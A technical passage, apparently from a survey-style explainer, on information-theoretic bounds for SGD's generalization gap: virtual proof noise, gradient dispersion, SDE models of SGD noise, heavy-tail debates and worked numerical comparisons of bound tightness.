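When a model has more parameters (d) than training examples (n), the formula can be wrong by orders of magnitude. A linear model can then fit every training label exactly, including the noise. For the solution with the smallest norm, *TPV* (Arpit, 2026) recovers the known result that label noise of variance σ² gives the predictions a variance of about σ²n/d, provided d is much larger than n and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. In this regime, adding parameters reduces the variance caused by label noise.

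With σ² = 1, n = 1,000 and d = 50,000, the formula predicts a gap of 50. The training loss is zero, so the actual gap is the population loss, which is about 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 if the true weights lie in the span of the training inputs. Estimating Σ from the training set gives a gap of zero, which is too low, because every per-example gradient is zero at an exact fit.

Stopping early also changes the formula, because the parameters have not yet reached ŵ. As in the earlier one-step calculation, the first small step opens a gap proportional to tr Σ. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same result by leaving one example out of a batch. This expression has no inverse Hessian, so at first a given amount of noise adds the same amount to the gap whatever its direction.

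A simple case connects this result to Takeuchi's. Suppose every example has a quadratic loss with the same Hessian, and full-batch descent takes small steps whose learning rates sum to t. In a direction with curvature h, the parameters have by then made a fraction 1 − e^(−ht) of the shift caused by the sample. Each term s/h in the gap shrinks by that fraction:

gap ≈ (s₁(1 − e^(−h₁t))/h₁ + … + s_d(1 − e^(−h_dt))/h_d)/n.

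For small t the gap is t · tr Σ/n, and for large t it is given by Takeuchi's formula. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a noise variance of 1 in each direction and n = 1,000, the gap is 0.001 at t = 1 and 0.006 at t = 10, and it levels off at 0.010. Nearly all the growth after t = 1 comes from the flat direction, where the curvature is 0.1. Stopping early avoids that growth but leaves the parameters short of w* in that direction, so the population loss may be higher than after full training.

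## How does information theory bound the gap by gradient noise along the path?

Unlike Takeuchi's formula, which requires a single well-determined minimum, information theory applies without a minimum or a convex loss, but it gives an upper bound on the generalization gap instead of an approximation. The bound depends on the mutual information between the trained parameters and the training set. This information accumulates during training, and the gradient dispersion at each step limits how much that step can add.

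### From information to the gap

Write W for the trained parameters, which are random because the training set S is random. Building on work by Russo and Zou, Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that

|expected generalization gap| ≤ √(2R² I(W; S)/n),

where I(W; S) is their mutual information. The number R limits how widely the loss varies between examples. For every fixed w and every number a, the loss on a random example z must satisfy

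E exp(a(ℓ(w, z) − Eℓ(w, z))) ≤ exp(a²R²/2).

The loss then has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Any loss between 0 and 1 meets the condition with R = 0.5.

The proof uses a general property of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P: for any function f, it is at least the average of f under Q minus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Let Q be the joint distribution of W and S, and let P be the distribution they would have if they were independent, so that the divergence is I(W; S). Take f to be a times the difference between the population loss and the training loss. Its average under Q is a times the expected gap. Under P, the parameters have nothing to do with the examples, so the training loss is a mean of n independent losses, and the average of e^f is at most exp(a²R²/(2n)). Hence

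I(W; S) ≥ a · gap − a²R²/(2n).

Setting a = n · gap/R² gives I(W; S) ≥ n · gap²/(2R²), which rearranges to the bound.

With 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 if the parameters contain no more than 1,000 nats of information about the training set. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Above 100,000 nats, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap.

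### Why the information can be infinite

Suppose the data are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the model is a single number w, and the loss is ½(w − z)². One full-batch step with learning rate 1 moves w to the mean of the training examples. The expected gap is only 1/(12n). But I(W; S) is infinite, because the mean is an exact function of the training set and can take a continuum of values, so its digits contain unlimited information about the data.

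Plain SGD has the same problem. From a fixed starting point, it can reach only finitely many results on a given training set, one for each order of the batches, but the results over all training sets can form a continuum. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* states that the information can be unbounded for nearly deterministic algorithms.

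One remedy, from Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, is to measure the information about each example separately and bound the gap by the average of √(2R² I(W; zᵢ)) over the training examples. A single example barely moves the mean, so I(W; zᵢ) is about 1/(2n). For n = 1,000 and R = 0.25, the bound is about 0.008, which is finite but still about 95 times the true gap.

The other remedy is to add noise to the parameters. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the mean of 1,000 examples reduces the information from infinity to at most 0.30 nats. Most work on SGD uses this method.

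### Algorithms that add real noise

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to every SGD update:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηₜĝₜ + εₜ,

where εₜ has standard deviation σₜ in every coordinate. Pensia, Jog and Loh showed in 2018 how to bound the information for such algorithms by adding up what each step contributes.

The final parameters are part of the training path, so they cannot contain more information about the data than the whole path does. The chain rule of mutual information splits the path's information about the data into a sum over steps, where each term is the information that one step adds given the path before it.

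To bound one term, compare the distribution of the next parameters given the data with a reference distribution that uses only the earlier path. The expected divergence between the two is at least the information added, whatever the reference. Given the data, the batch and the path, the next parameters are Gaussian with center Wₜ − ηₜĝₜ. If the reference is a Gaussian with the same spread and center Wₜ, the divergence is ηₜ²‖ĝₜ‖²/(2σₜ²), by the formula for two Gaussians. When no gradient norm exceeds L, the total is

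I(W_T; S) ≤ (L²/2) Σ ηₜ²/σₜ².

The gradient norm appears here only because the reference predicts that the parameters will stay where they are. A better prediction is a step along the population gradient m(Wₜ), which the reference may use because it depends on the current parameters and not on the training set. The squared norm ‖ĝₜ‖² then becomes ‖ĝₜ − m(Wₜ)‖², whose expected value is the gradient dispersion. With this choice, Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, obtain

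gap ≤ √((R²/n) Σ (ηₜ²/σₜ²) E‖ĝₜ − m(Wₜ)‖²)

for SGLD. A large gradient therefore costs nothing in this bound if every data set would have produced it. Only the departure from the population gradient counts.

*Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) describes two other ways to improve on the global cap L. Negrea and co-authors (2019) replaced L with a gradient prediction residual, the error in predicting the gradient from part of the training data. Li, Luo and Qiao (2020) combined stability with PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the gap by how far the distribution of trained parameters diverges from one chosen without the data. Their bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but it requires a learning rate of at most order 1/L. For the small MNIST network in which Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated L at 79, 1/L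 is about 0.01.

Wang and colleagues also derive bounds of order 1/n for SGLD, using the variance of the gradients instead of their squared norm and placing no limit on the learning rate. In their bounds, an example contributes less if SGLD used it early, because the noise added in later steps obscures its effect. In the chain-rule sum, by contrast, a step adds the same amount whether it comes first or last.

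### Noise that exists only in the proof

Real noise makes the algorithm worse at fitting its training data, and few people train networks this way. Neu and colleagues therefore add the noise only in the proof. SGD runs as usual and produces W₁, W₂ and so on. Alongside it, the proof defines a second path

W̃ₜ₊₁ = W̃ₜ − ηₜĝₜ + εₜ, with W̃₁ = W₁,

where the gradient ĝₜ is still the one that SGD computed at Wₜ. The noise thus never affects the gradients. It simply accumulates, and W̃ₜ is Wₜ plus Gaussian noise whose variance is the sum of the earlier σ².

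The noisy parameters W̃_T carry finite information, so the Xu–Raginsky bound applies to them. To get back to the real parameters, write

gap at W_T = gap at W̃_T + [rise in training loss from W_T to W̃_T] − [rise in population loss from W_T to W̃_T],

with every term averaged. The resulting bound depends on three quantities:

- The gradient variance Vₜ is the expected value of ‖ĝₜ − m(Wₜ)‖². In spite of its name it is the gradient dispersion.
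- The gradient sensitivity Γₜ is the expected value of ‖m(Wₜ + ξₜ) − m(Wₜ)‖², where ξₜ is the noise accumulated so far. It measures how much the noise would change the population gradient.
- The value sensitivity is the expected change in the loss when the accumulated noise moves the final parameters. The bound uses the difference between its values for the population loss and the training loss.

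Neu and colleagues state the result as

|gap| ≤ √((4R²/n) Σ (ηₜ²/σₜ²) E[Vₜ + Γₜ]) + |difference in value sensitivity|.

The first part is the trajectory term. The second is often called the flatness term because it is small when the loss changes little around the final parameters.

The gradient sensitivity enters because the reference distribution may use the noisy path but not the real one. It can predict a step along m(W̃ₜ), while SGD takes a step along ĝₜ, computed at Wₜ. The difference is

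ĝₜ − m(W̃ₜ) = (ĝₜ − m(Wₜ)) + (m(Wₜ) − m(W̃ₜ)).

Its expected squared length is at most 2(Vₜ + Γₜ), so a step adds at most ηₜ²E[Vₜ + Γₜ]/σₜ² of information. This argument, from the 2026 paper on predictable noise, gives a factor of 2R², which is smaller than the stated 4R² and so confirms it. Neu and colleagues instead compare two independently perturbed runs, and the steps of their proof give 8R², as in Wang and Mao's restatement.

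The bound holds for every sequence of noise levels fixed in advance, so we can try many sequences on the same training run to find the tightest bound. SGLD would need a new run for each sequence. The argument also covers momentum if we treat the running average of past gradients as part of the parameters.

For a smooth loss and one pass in small batches, Neu and colleagues' bound does not shrink as the number of training examples n grows if the learning rate is proportional to 1/√n. A learning rate proportional to 1/n gives a bound of order n^(−1/3), but the learning rates then sum to a constant however much data there is. For smooth convex losses, the stability bound is of order 1/√n at the larger learning rate. But Neu and colleagues' bound does not require a cap on the gradient norm, and curvature does not change the exponent of n, whereas it does in Hardt and colleagues' non-convex bound.

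Some properties of the bound don't match practice well. It improves with batch size, although larger batches often generalize worse in experiments. Averaging the parameters over the last part of training stabilizes many algorithms but does not improve the bound. Neu and colleagues trace this to the first step of the proof, which replaces the information in the final parameters with the information in the whole path. Their results also do not explain why SGD would follow a path with little gradient variance, and they doubt that anyone could prove a matching lower bound.

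### Removing the sensitivity term

The gradient sensitivity tends to grow during training because the proof noise accumulates. Wang and Mao, in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove it by choosing a reference that needs no parameters at all. They predict every gradient at step t with one fixed vector a, the average gradient over all training sets, starting points and examples. Their bound is

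|gap| ≤ √((R²d/n) Σ log(1 + ηₜ²Vₜ/(dσₜ²))) + |difference in value sensitivity|,

where d is the number of parameters and Vₜ is now the expected value of ‖ĝₜ − a‖².

The bound follows from an inequality for a single step:

information added ≤ (d/2) log(1 + η²V/(dσ²)).

Its proof uses differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a continuous distribution is. A Gaussian in d dimensions with variance s² in every direction has entropy (d/2) log(2πe s²), and no other distribution with the same mean squared length has higher entropy. Let X = −η(ĝ − a) + ε be the noisy step shifted by the constant ηa, a shift that does not affect the information.

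The information that X carries about the data is its entropy minus the entropy that remains when the data are known. Knowing the gradient as well can only lower the remaining entropy, and it leaves only ε random, so the remaining entropy is at least (d/2) log(2πe σ²). The noise is independent of the gradient and has mean zero, so the expected squared length of X is η²V + dσ², and the entropy of X is at most (d/2) log(2πe(η²V + dσ²)/d). Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound gives the inequality. The chain rule conditions each step on the earlier noisy path, so V varies with that path, but the inequality still holds with the average V because the logarithm is concave.

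For the mean of 1,000 numbers, d = η = 1, V = 1/12,000 (the variance of the mean), and σ = 0.01. The inequality then gives ½ log(1 + 0.83), which is the 0.30 nats quoted above.

Wang and Mao also call their V gradient dispersion, but they center it differently. Neu and colleagues subtract the population gradient at the current parameters, so their V compares gradients at the same point. Wang and Mao subtract a single average over all runs, so their V also includes differences between runs. Suppose the loss is ½w² for every example, and half of the runs are at w = 1 and half at w = −1. Every example has gradient w, so Neu and colleagues' V is zero. Wang and Mao's V is 1, because the average over the runs is zero. The gap is zero because the loss does not depend on the example. But Neu and colleagues' bound is above zero once proof noise has accumulated, because it includes a term for gradient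 sensitivity, which here equals the variance of that noise.

At given parameters, Wang and Mao's V is generally larger than Neu and colleagues' V. They argue that the difference is small near a minimum, where gradients are small, and that removing a term that grows more than makes up for the difference. They also prove an intermediate bound whose center depends on the noisy parameters. This bound is strictly tighter than Neu and colleagues' but harder to compute.

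### The price of the noise

Take a network with a million parameters, trained for 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.1. Let V = 1 at every step, σ = 0.01 and R = 0.5. Then η²V/(dσ²) is 0.0001, and each step adds at most 50 nats. The total is 500,000 nats, and the trajectory term is

√(2 · 0.25 · 500,000/50,000) = √5 ≈ 2.2.

This already makes the bound useless for a loss between 0 and 1, and the flatness term adds to it. After 10,000 steps, the noise added in the proof has accumulated to a standard deviation of √10,000 · 0.01 = 1 in every coordinate, which is large compared with typical network weights. By the flatness formula, noise of variance s² raises the training loss by about ½s² tr H, where H is the Hessian of the training loss.

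More noise reduces the trajectory term but raises the loss. For tr H = 1:

| σ per step | Trajectory term | Accumulated noise per coordinate | Rise in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22.3 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 10 | 50 |

The noise also raises the population loss, and strictly only the difference between the two rises matters. The paper on predictable noise writes this difference, to second order, as a mismatch between the curvatures of the loss on training data and on new data. Since the population loss is unknown, Wang and Mao assume that noise does not lower it, and they keep only the rise in the training loss. With log(1 + x) ≤ x and the same σ at every step, their bound becomes

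gap ≤ (R/σ)√(η² ΣVₜ/n) + ½Tσ² tr H.

Minimizing over σ gives

gap ≤ (3/2) · ((R²η²T/n) · ΣVₜ · tr H)^(1/3).

In the example, the bound equals 1.5 · (5 tr H)^(1/3), or about 2.6 when tr H = 1. It falls below 1 only if tr H is less than about 0.06, an average curvature of 6 · 10⁻⁸ per parameter. Reducing the dispersion V also lowers the bound, to about 0.55 if V averages 0.01 along the path and tr H = 1.

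The logarithm makes little difference here. It matters only when η²V is comparable to dσ², and the trajectory term is then close to R√(dT/n). A term of that size is useful only if the number of parameters times the number of steps is not much larger than the number of examples.

For linear regression with inputs of length 1, the squared gradient norm on an example is twice its loss, and tr H is 1, so the bound depends on the losses along the path and no longer on d. With an average loss of 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is about 0.70. Wang and Mao prove a similar result for a two-layer network whose units output zero for negative inputs, when SGD trains only the first layer. Units that output zero do not contribute to the bound.

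The formula does not favor small learning rates overall. A smaller learning rate η reduces the trajectory term, but it also affects where training ends. In Wang and Mao's experiments, changing the learning rate moved the trajectory and flatness terms in opposite directions, and so did changing the batch size.

The product of ΣVₜ and tr H also doesn't depend on the direction of the gradient noise. In the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a total gradient variance of 2, the product at each step is 2 · 10.1 however the variance is split between the two directions. Neu and colleagues allow proof noise with a different variance in each direction, which makes the bound less dependent on how parameters are scaled. If sᵢ and hᵢ are the gradient variance and curvature in direction i, the best such noise replaces the product with (√(s₁h₁) + √(s₂h₂))². This is 20 when all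 the gradient noise is in the steep direction and 0.2 when it is all in the flat one. By Takeuchi's formula, however, the gap at the minimum is 100 times as large when the noise is in the flat direction. Both bounds remain valid, but a smaller bound does not imply a smaller gap.

### Noise that follows the training history

All these bounds require noise levels fixed before training, but the best level depends on the path training takes. Hiding the gradients takes more noise where they vary widely than where they agree. Neu and colleagues thought adaptive noise was possible but did not work out the details.

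The 2026 paper lets the covariance of the proof noise at each step depend on anything earlier in the run, such as parameters, batches, gradients and their running averages, but not on the current batch or gradient, or anything later. Probabilists call such a quantity predictable. Given the past, the noise is still Gaussian with a known covariance, so the proof can still compare two Gaussians.

The difficulty lies in the reference distribution, which must not depend on the training set. A noise level computed from past gradients does depend on it, so the reference generally needs a covariance of its own. It can take this from the noisy path or, for instance, from a separate imaginary run on fresh data. If A is the actual covariance and B the reference covariance, the mismatch adds

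½ E[tr(B⁻¹A) − d + log(det B/det A)]

to the information at each step. The deviation of the gradient is now weighted by B⁻¹ instead of 1/σ². The extra cost disappears if the noise levels are fixed, if they come from random numbers unrelated to the data, or if the noisy path alone determines them.

For noise that is equal in all directions, with actual variance σ² and reference variance r², the penalty is (d/2) E[σ²/r² − 1 + log(r²/σ²)], which grows with the number of parameters d. With a million parameters, a variance 1% above the reference adds about 25 nats per step, half of what the gradient contributed in the example above. A variance 10% above it adds about 2,300 nats. Adaptive noise can therefore tighten the bound for a large network only if the reference predicts the noise variance almost exactly. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable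 Virtual Noise* does not claim that adapting the noise improves the bound in general, and its theorem covers plain SGD, not optimizers such as Adam that adapt the updates themselves.

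## What follows if SGD's own noise is used in the bound?

The bounds on SGD in the previous section rely on noise that exists only in the proof. In *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (2022, revised in 2024), Wang and Mao use SGD's own gradient noise instead, on the assumption that it is Gaussian. Their model of SGD is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηḡₜ + η√Cₜ Nₜ,

where Nₜ is a standard Gaussian vector and √Cₜ is the matrix square root of the covariance of the mini-batch gradient. Each step has the same mean and covariance as an SGD step. In the limit of very small steps the model becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a continuous path under constant random disturbance.

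The resulting bound holds for the model. To apply it to SGD, we must add the difference between the generalization gaps of SGD and the model. Theory shows that this difference is small when the learning rate is very small, but the case for ignoring it at larger learning rates rests on experiments.

### Does the model behave like SGD?

Simulating the model directly would require a matrix with d² entries at every step. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) avoid this matrix in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*. A mini-batch gradient is a weighted sum of all n per-example gradients, with weight 1/b for examples in the batch and 0 for the rest. Replacing these weights with Gaussian weights that have the same mean and covariance gives a Gaussian sum with exactly the covariance C. Computing this sum takes only the gradient of one weighted training loss.

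This Gaussian version reached about the same test accuracy as SGD on three image tasks, the largest of which was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Wu, Hu and colleagues explain why using a quadratic loss. Its gradient is linear in the parameters, so the noise adds up linearly and the expected loss depends only on the noise's mean and covariance. They also cite earlier experiments showing that the covariance between parameters matters. In those experiments, noise with the right variance for each parameter but no correlation between parameters did much worse than SGD.

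Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with batches of 125. Test accuracy was 89.4% for SGD, 89.3% for full-batch descent with matching Gaussian noise, and 75.5% for full-batch descent without noise. Wang and Mao repeated the comparison on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with ten random seeds. The Gaussian-noise model also reproduced how the full-batch gradient norm, the Hessian trace and the distance from the starting point changed during training.

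The continuous equation is less reliable. The expected squared length of an SGD step is η²(‖ḡ‖² + tr C), but when one step is split into many tiny ones, only the noise term remains. For networks with normalization layers, Li and colleagues proved that the approximation fails if ‖ḡ‖² is too large compared with tr C late in training. In their experiments, it failed at a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4. Wang and Mao's first bounds use the model with discrete steps, so this failure does not affect them. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) extends the continuous approximation to the optimizers Adam and RMSprop and finds that it works in common vision and language settings.

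### The dispute over heavy tails

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, reject the assumption that the noise is Gaussian and model it with α-stable distributions. The Gaussian is the case α = 2. For smaller α, the probability density of a large value x falls like 1/|x|^(α+1) and the variance is infinite. Such noise occasionally causes large jumps, which would let SGD leave narrow minima however deep they are. Their estimates of α were well below 2 for all the networks they tested on three image data sets, and larger batches hardly changed them.

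Their estimate assumes that the noise in every parameter has the same distribution. Suppose every parameter's noise is Gaussian, but the standard deviation is 10 for 1% of parameters and 1 for the rest. About 0.6% of the pooled values then exceed 5 in absolute value, compared with 0.04% for a single Gaussian of the same variance, so the pooled noise looks heavy-tailed even though each parameter's noise is Gaussian. Li and colleagues prove that the 2019 method can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

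*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) separates variation across a network's parameters from variation across iterations. Across parameters, gradients followed a power law in 81.8% of iterations. Across iterations, the gradient of a single parameter was consistent with a Gaussian for 66.8% of parameters and followed a power law for none. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) attributes apparent heavy tails to batches too small for the noise to have become Gaussian. This explanation fits poorly with the 2019 experiments, where batch size had little effect. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) found no heavy tails at random initialization in its image tasks and had to add them artificially. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural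 Networks* (2019), a follow-up by proponents of the heavy-tail view, acknowledges that noise can be Gaussian at the start of training with large batches.

With a finite training set, the variance of SGD noise at given parameters cannot be infinite, because the number of possible batches is finite. But SGD noise is often not Gaussian either. Direct comparisons of test accuracy matter more for generalization than the shape of the tails, and they favor the Gaussian model.

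### The bound

Given the data and the current parameters, the model's next step is Gaussian with covariance η²C. As before, we compare it with a reference that cannot depend on the training set. Let the reference be a step along some vector a, plus Gaussian noise of variance η²s² in every direction. The divergence between the two is

½[(‖ḡ − a‖² + tr C)/s² + d log s² − d − log det C].

The learning rate cancels because it scales the step and its noise equally. Write h₁ for the average of ‖ḡ − a‖² + tr C over training sets that could have led to the current parameters. The best s² is h₁/d, which gives

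|gap| ≤ √((R²/n) Σ E[d log(h₁/d) − log det C]).

This is Theorem 3.1 with one correction. The paper replaces log det C with the sum of the logarithms of C's diagonal entries, but the two are equal only if C is diagonal. Otherwise the determinant is smaller than the product of the diagonal entries, so the printed bound is smaller than the one proved. For two parameters whose noise has variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the diagonal logarithms sum to 0, but −log det C is −log 0.19, or 1.66.

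If the reference vector a is the population gradient, h₁ is the gradient dispersion. The paper simplifies h₁ to the trace of the population covariance divided by b, as if the parameters were still independent of the training examples.

If a is zero and the batch size is one, h₁ is the mean squared per-example gradient norm, by the identity from the first section. Wang and Mao infer that controlling the gradient norm throughout training controls generalization. They cite gradient clipping and gradient-norm penalties as practices that fit this result.

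### Does a smaller gradient norm lower the bound?

Scaling every per-example gradient by the same constant k multiplies h₁ and every variance by k², so d log(h₁/d) and log det C both increase by 2d log k and their difference does not change. Halving all the gradients at a step therefore leaves that step's contribution unchanged, because the noise shrinks with the gradients and hides them no better than before. With noise of fixed size, added only in the proof, halving the gradients would cut the information added to about a quarter.

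To see what does matter, ignore any variation in C and ḡ between training sets and split the contribution of one step into two parts:

d log(1 + ‖ḡ − a‖²/tr C) + [d log(tr C/d) − log det C].

The first part depends on how large the mean gradient is, measured from the reference, compared with the noise. The second depends on how unevenly the noise is spread, and it is zero only if the variance is the same in every direction. Some two-parameter cases with a = 0 and a batch size of one:

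| Mean gradient | Noise variances | Mean squared gradient norm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 1.66 |
| (0, 0) | 0.19 and 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.66 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.58 |

The first two rows have the same gradient norm and total variance but different contributions. In the last two rows, reducing the noise lowers the gradient norm but more than quadruples the contribution, because the mean gradient stays the same and is therefore larger relative to the noise.

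Clipping can also raise the bound. Clipping the four gradients from the first section, (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), to a norm of 2 changes only (3, 0). The mean squared norm falls from 4.5 to 3.25, but the contribution to the bound rises from 0.52 to 0.65 because the noise becomes less even. In other cases clipping could make the noise more even. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect smaller gradients to reduce the gap.

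### Comparing the sample with the population

The penalty for uneven noise comes from a reference that spreads its own noise evenly. Theorem 3.2 removes it by giving the reference the population gradient as its center and the population gradient covariance Σ_pop, divided by b, as its covariance. When the batch is much smaller than the training set, the bound becomes

|gap| ≤ √((R²/n) Σ E[log det Σ_pop − log det Σ]),

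again with determinants in place of the paper's diagonal entries. Variances of 1.9 and 0.1 now contribute nothing if the population has the same variances. Only a mismatch between the training examples and the population counts, and rescaling all gradients still has no effect.

Σ and Σ_pop differ somewhat by chance alone. If per-example gradients are Gaussian and the parameters are independent of the data, log det Σ_pop − log det Σ averages about d(d + 3)/(2n) when d is much smaller than n. With d = 50 parameters and n = 1,000 examples, this is about 1.3 at every step. Training widens the mismatch when it shrinks gradients on the training examples but not on new ones. However, the proof again treats the examples as independent of the current parameters. Without that assumption, the divergence contains another term, which compares the training gradients' squared distances from the population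 gradient with the values expected under Σ_pop.

### Singular noise and long training

One of the two weaknesses Wang and Mao acknowledge is that the noise covariance C must be invertible. The n deviations gᵢ − ḡ sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. A network with at least as many parameters as training examples therefore has directions without gradient noise, which makes det C zero and the bound infinite. In those directions, the model's step reveals the full-batch gradient exactly.

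The diagonal formula does not reveal this, because every parameter can have positive variance even when the full matrix is singular. Wang and Mao estimated the mismatch in Theorem 3.2 from 100 training and 100 test examples. A covariance matrix estimated from 100 examples has rank at most 99, so for their networks only the diagonal version could be finite. They suggest restricting the analysis to a subspace in which the noise is invertible, but leave open how to find one. The subspace spanned by the training gradients would not work, because it changes with the training set and the reference cannot depend on that set.

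The other weakness is that every step adds to the sum. In the stability bounds for convex losses, a decreasing learning rate slows this growth, but it can't here because the learning rate has cancelled. Wang and Mao note that the sum could stop growing if the gradient norm became negligible. By the rescaling argument, however, smaller gradients don't generally solve the problem, because they add just as much if the relative noise stays the same.

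### Bounds from the end of training

To avoid the sum, Wang and Mao also bound the information in the final parameters directly. They assume that the loss is quadratic around a minimum ŵ and that training has continued until the distribution of the parameters around ŵ no longer changes. Each step multiplies the deviation from ŵ by I − ηH and adds noise with covariance η²C, so the covariance Λ of the final parameters satisfies

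Λ = (I − ηH)Λ(I − ηH) + η²C.

In a direction with curvature h and mini-batch noise variance c, this gives a variance of ηc/(h(2 − ηh)). Two further assumptions simplify it. If Σ equals H, so that c = h/b, and ηh is much smaller than 2, the variance is η/(2b) in every direction. Comparing this distribution with a Gaussian centered at w̄, the average minimum over training sets, gives

|gap| ≤ R√((d/n) log(1 + (2b/(ηd)) E‖ŵ − w̄‖²)).

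The starting point of training can replace w̄, which turns the formula into a bound based on how far the parameters travel.

The resulting bound contains neither gradient norm nor training time. For a given distance between minima, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch lowers the bound by spreading the final parameters more widely. This agrees with experiments in which a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size improved generalization, within limits, but it does not explain them. In the earlier linear regression with 50 uncorrelated inputs, 1,000 examples and noise variance 1, raising the batch size b from 1 to 10 at learning rate η = 0.01 would multiply the bound by about 2.5. The actual generalization gap would stay the same, because the extra spread from a smaller batch raises the training and population losses equally on average.

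Another version compares the minimum with the one found after leaving out a single example. If the loss lies between 0 and M,

gap ≤ E√((M²b/(2η)) ‖ŵ − ŵ₋ᵢ‖²),

where ŵ₋ᵢ is the minimum without example i. When leaving out one example moves the minimum by order 1/n, the gap is also of order 1/n. Unlike Hardt and colleagues' stability bounds, this one needs no cap on the gradient norm.

These results avoid the problem of singular noise by assumption. Setting Σ equal to H puts noise in every curved direction, but Zhang and colleagues found that the two are not proportional in trained networks. The condition on ηh often holds only after the learning rate has been reduced. In Wang and Mao's experiments, the bounds based on distance increased with the number of training examples, even though the generalization gap decreased. A version that kept the measured Hessian and noise covariance decreased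 along with the gap.

### Which noise would be best?

In *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise with covariance A to each SGD update and find the A that minimizes a bound of this kind. More noise always improves the bound but makes training worse, so they fix tr A. In their experiments, two noises with the same trace but different shapes gave almost the same training curve, while noises with the same tr(HA) did not.

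Their reference is computed from all but one of the training examples. Each step's term in the bound is proportional to tr(A⁻¹Σ_pop), because gradients vary with covariance Σ_pop when the missing example changes, and the added noise, with covariance A, has to mask that variation. If the two matrices share principal directions, with gradient variances vᵢ and added variances aᵢ, minimizing Σ vᵢ/aᵢ for a fixed Σ aᵢ makes aᵢ proportional to √vᵢ. The best A is therefore proportional to the square root of the population gradient covariance.

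Suppose the gradient variances in two directions are 1.9 and 0.1, and the total added variance is 2. To compare noise shapes, divide each gradient variance by the added variance in the same direction and sum the results, where a lower sum is better. Equal noise gives 1.9 + 0.1 = 2, while the optimal variances, about 1.63 and 0.37, give 1.44. Noise with the shape of SGD's own covariance has variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and gives 1 + 1 = 2, and it ties with equal noise in any number of dimensions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take the optimum's similarity to the gradient covariance as evidence that SGD's noise is superior, but SGD's noise is no better than equal noise of the same total variance by their criterion.

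The ranking can change with the reference. They prove that if the reference has equal noise in every direction, the best added noise has the same principal directions as the gradient covariance on the training set, with variances in the same order but less uneven. They tested the square-root rule on a network with 11,330 parameters and 10,000 images of clothing. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was about ten million times the 500th largest, so the shape of the noise could matter a lot. Square-root noise gave a smaller generalization gap than equal noise at nearly the same training loss. Its gap was also closer to that of plain SGD, which their theory does not cover.

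## How tight are these bounds, and where do they fail?

A bound can be correct and still lie far above the generalization gap. In the earlier example of a network with a million parameters, Wang and Mao's 2022 bound was about 2.6 for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Measurements on trained networks show how the bounds compare with real gaps and where the two change in opposite directions.

### Computed values

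In 2022, Wang and Mao computed their bound for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of each network and, separately, the share of random labels in the training and test data. In all four comparisons, the bound rose and fell with the generalization gap. It fell as the networks widened, whereas classical bounds based on parameter count rise. But it did not match the size of the gap. Their plots use a logarithmic axis, on which a bound that is always ten times too large would run parallel to the gap.

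The dispersion in the theorem includes differences between runs on different training sets. Wang and Mao estimated it from single batches with a fixed starting point, so the value they computed can be smaller than the actual bound.

In *Two Facets*, Wang and Mao compared the 2022 bound with their later one, which uses SGD's own noise and the mismatch between the training and population gradient covariances. The later bound came out lower, but they left out the constant R and warn that the values do not show the true order of the bounds, so the numbers cannot be read as gaps. Leaving out R can even change the ranking, because the later bound is proportional to R, while the 2022 bound with the best noise level is proportional to R^(2/3). For a loss between 0 and 12, R can be 6, which multiplies the later bound by 6 and the 2022 bound by only 3.3.

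### The sums grow with training time

Every step adds to the trajectory term, but the gap itself can stop growing, as it did in the earlier quadratic example.

Sampling error alone can make the bound in *Two Facets* too loose to be useful. With 50 parameters and 1,000 examples, chance differences between the two covariances add about 1.3 at every step. If R = 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 after about 3,000 steps, or three passes through the data at batch size one, even if the model has not overfitted at all.

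The 2022 bound also grows with the number of steps. If the learning rate and the dispersion stay constant, ten times as many steps make it about 4.6 times as large.

### Smaller batches raise the bound

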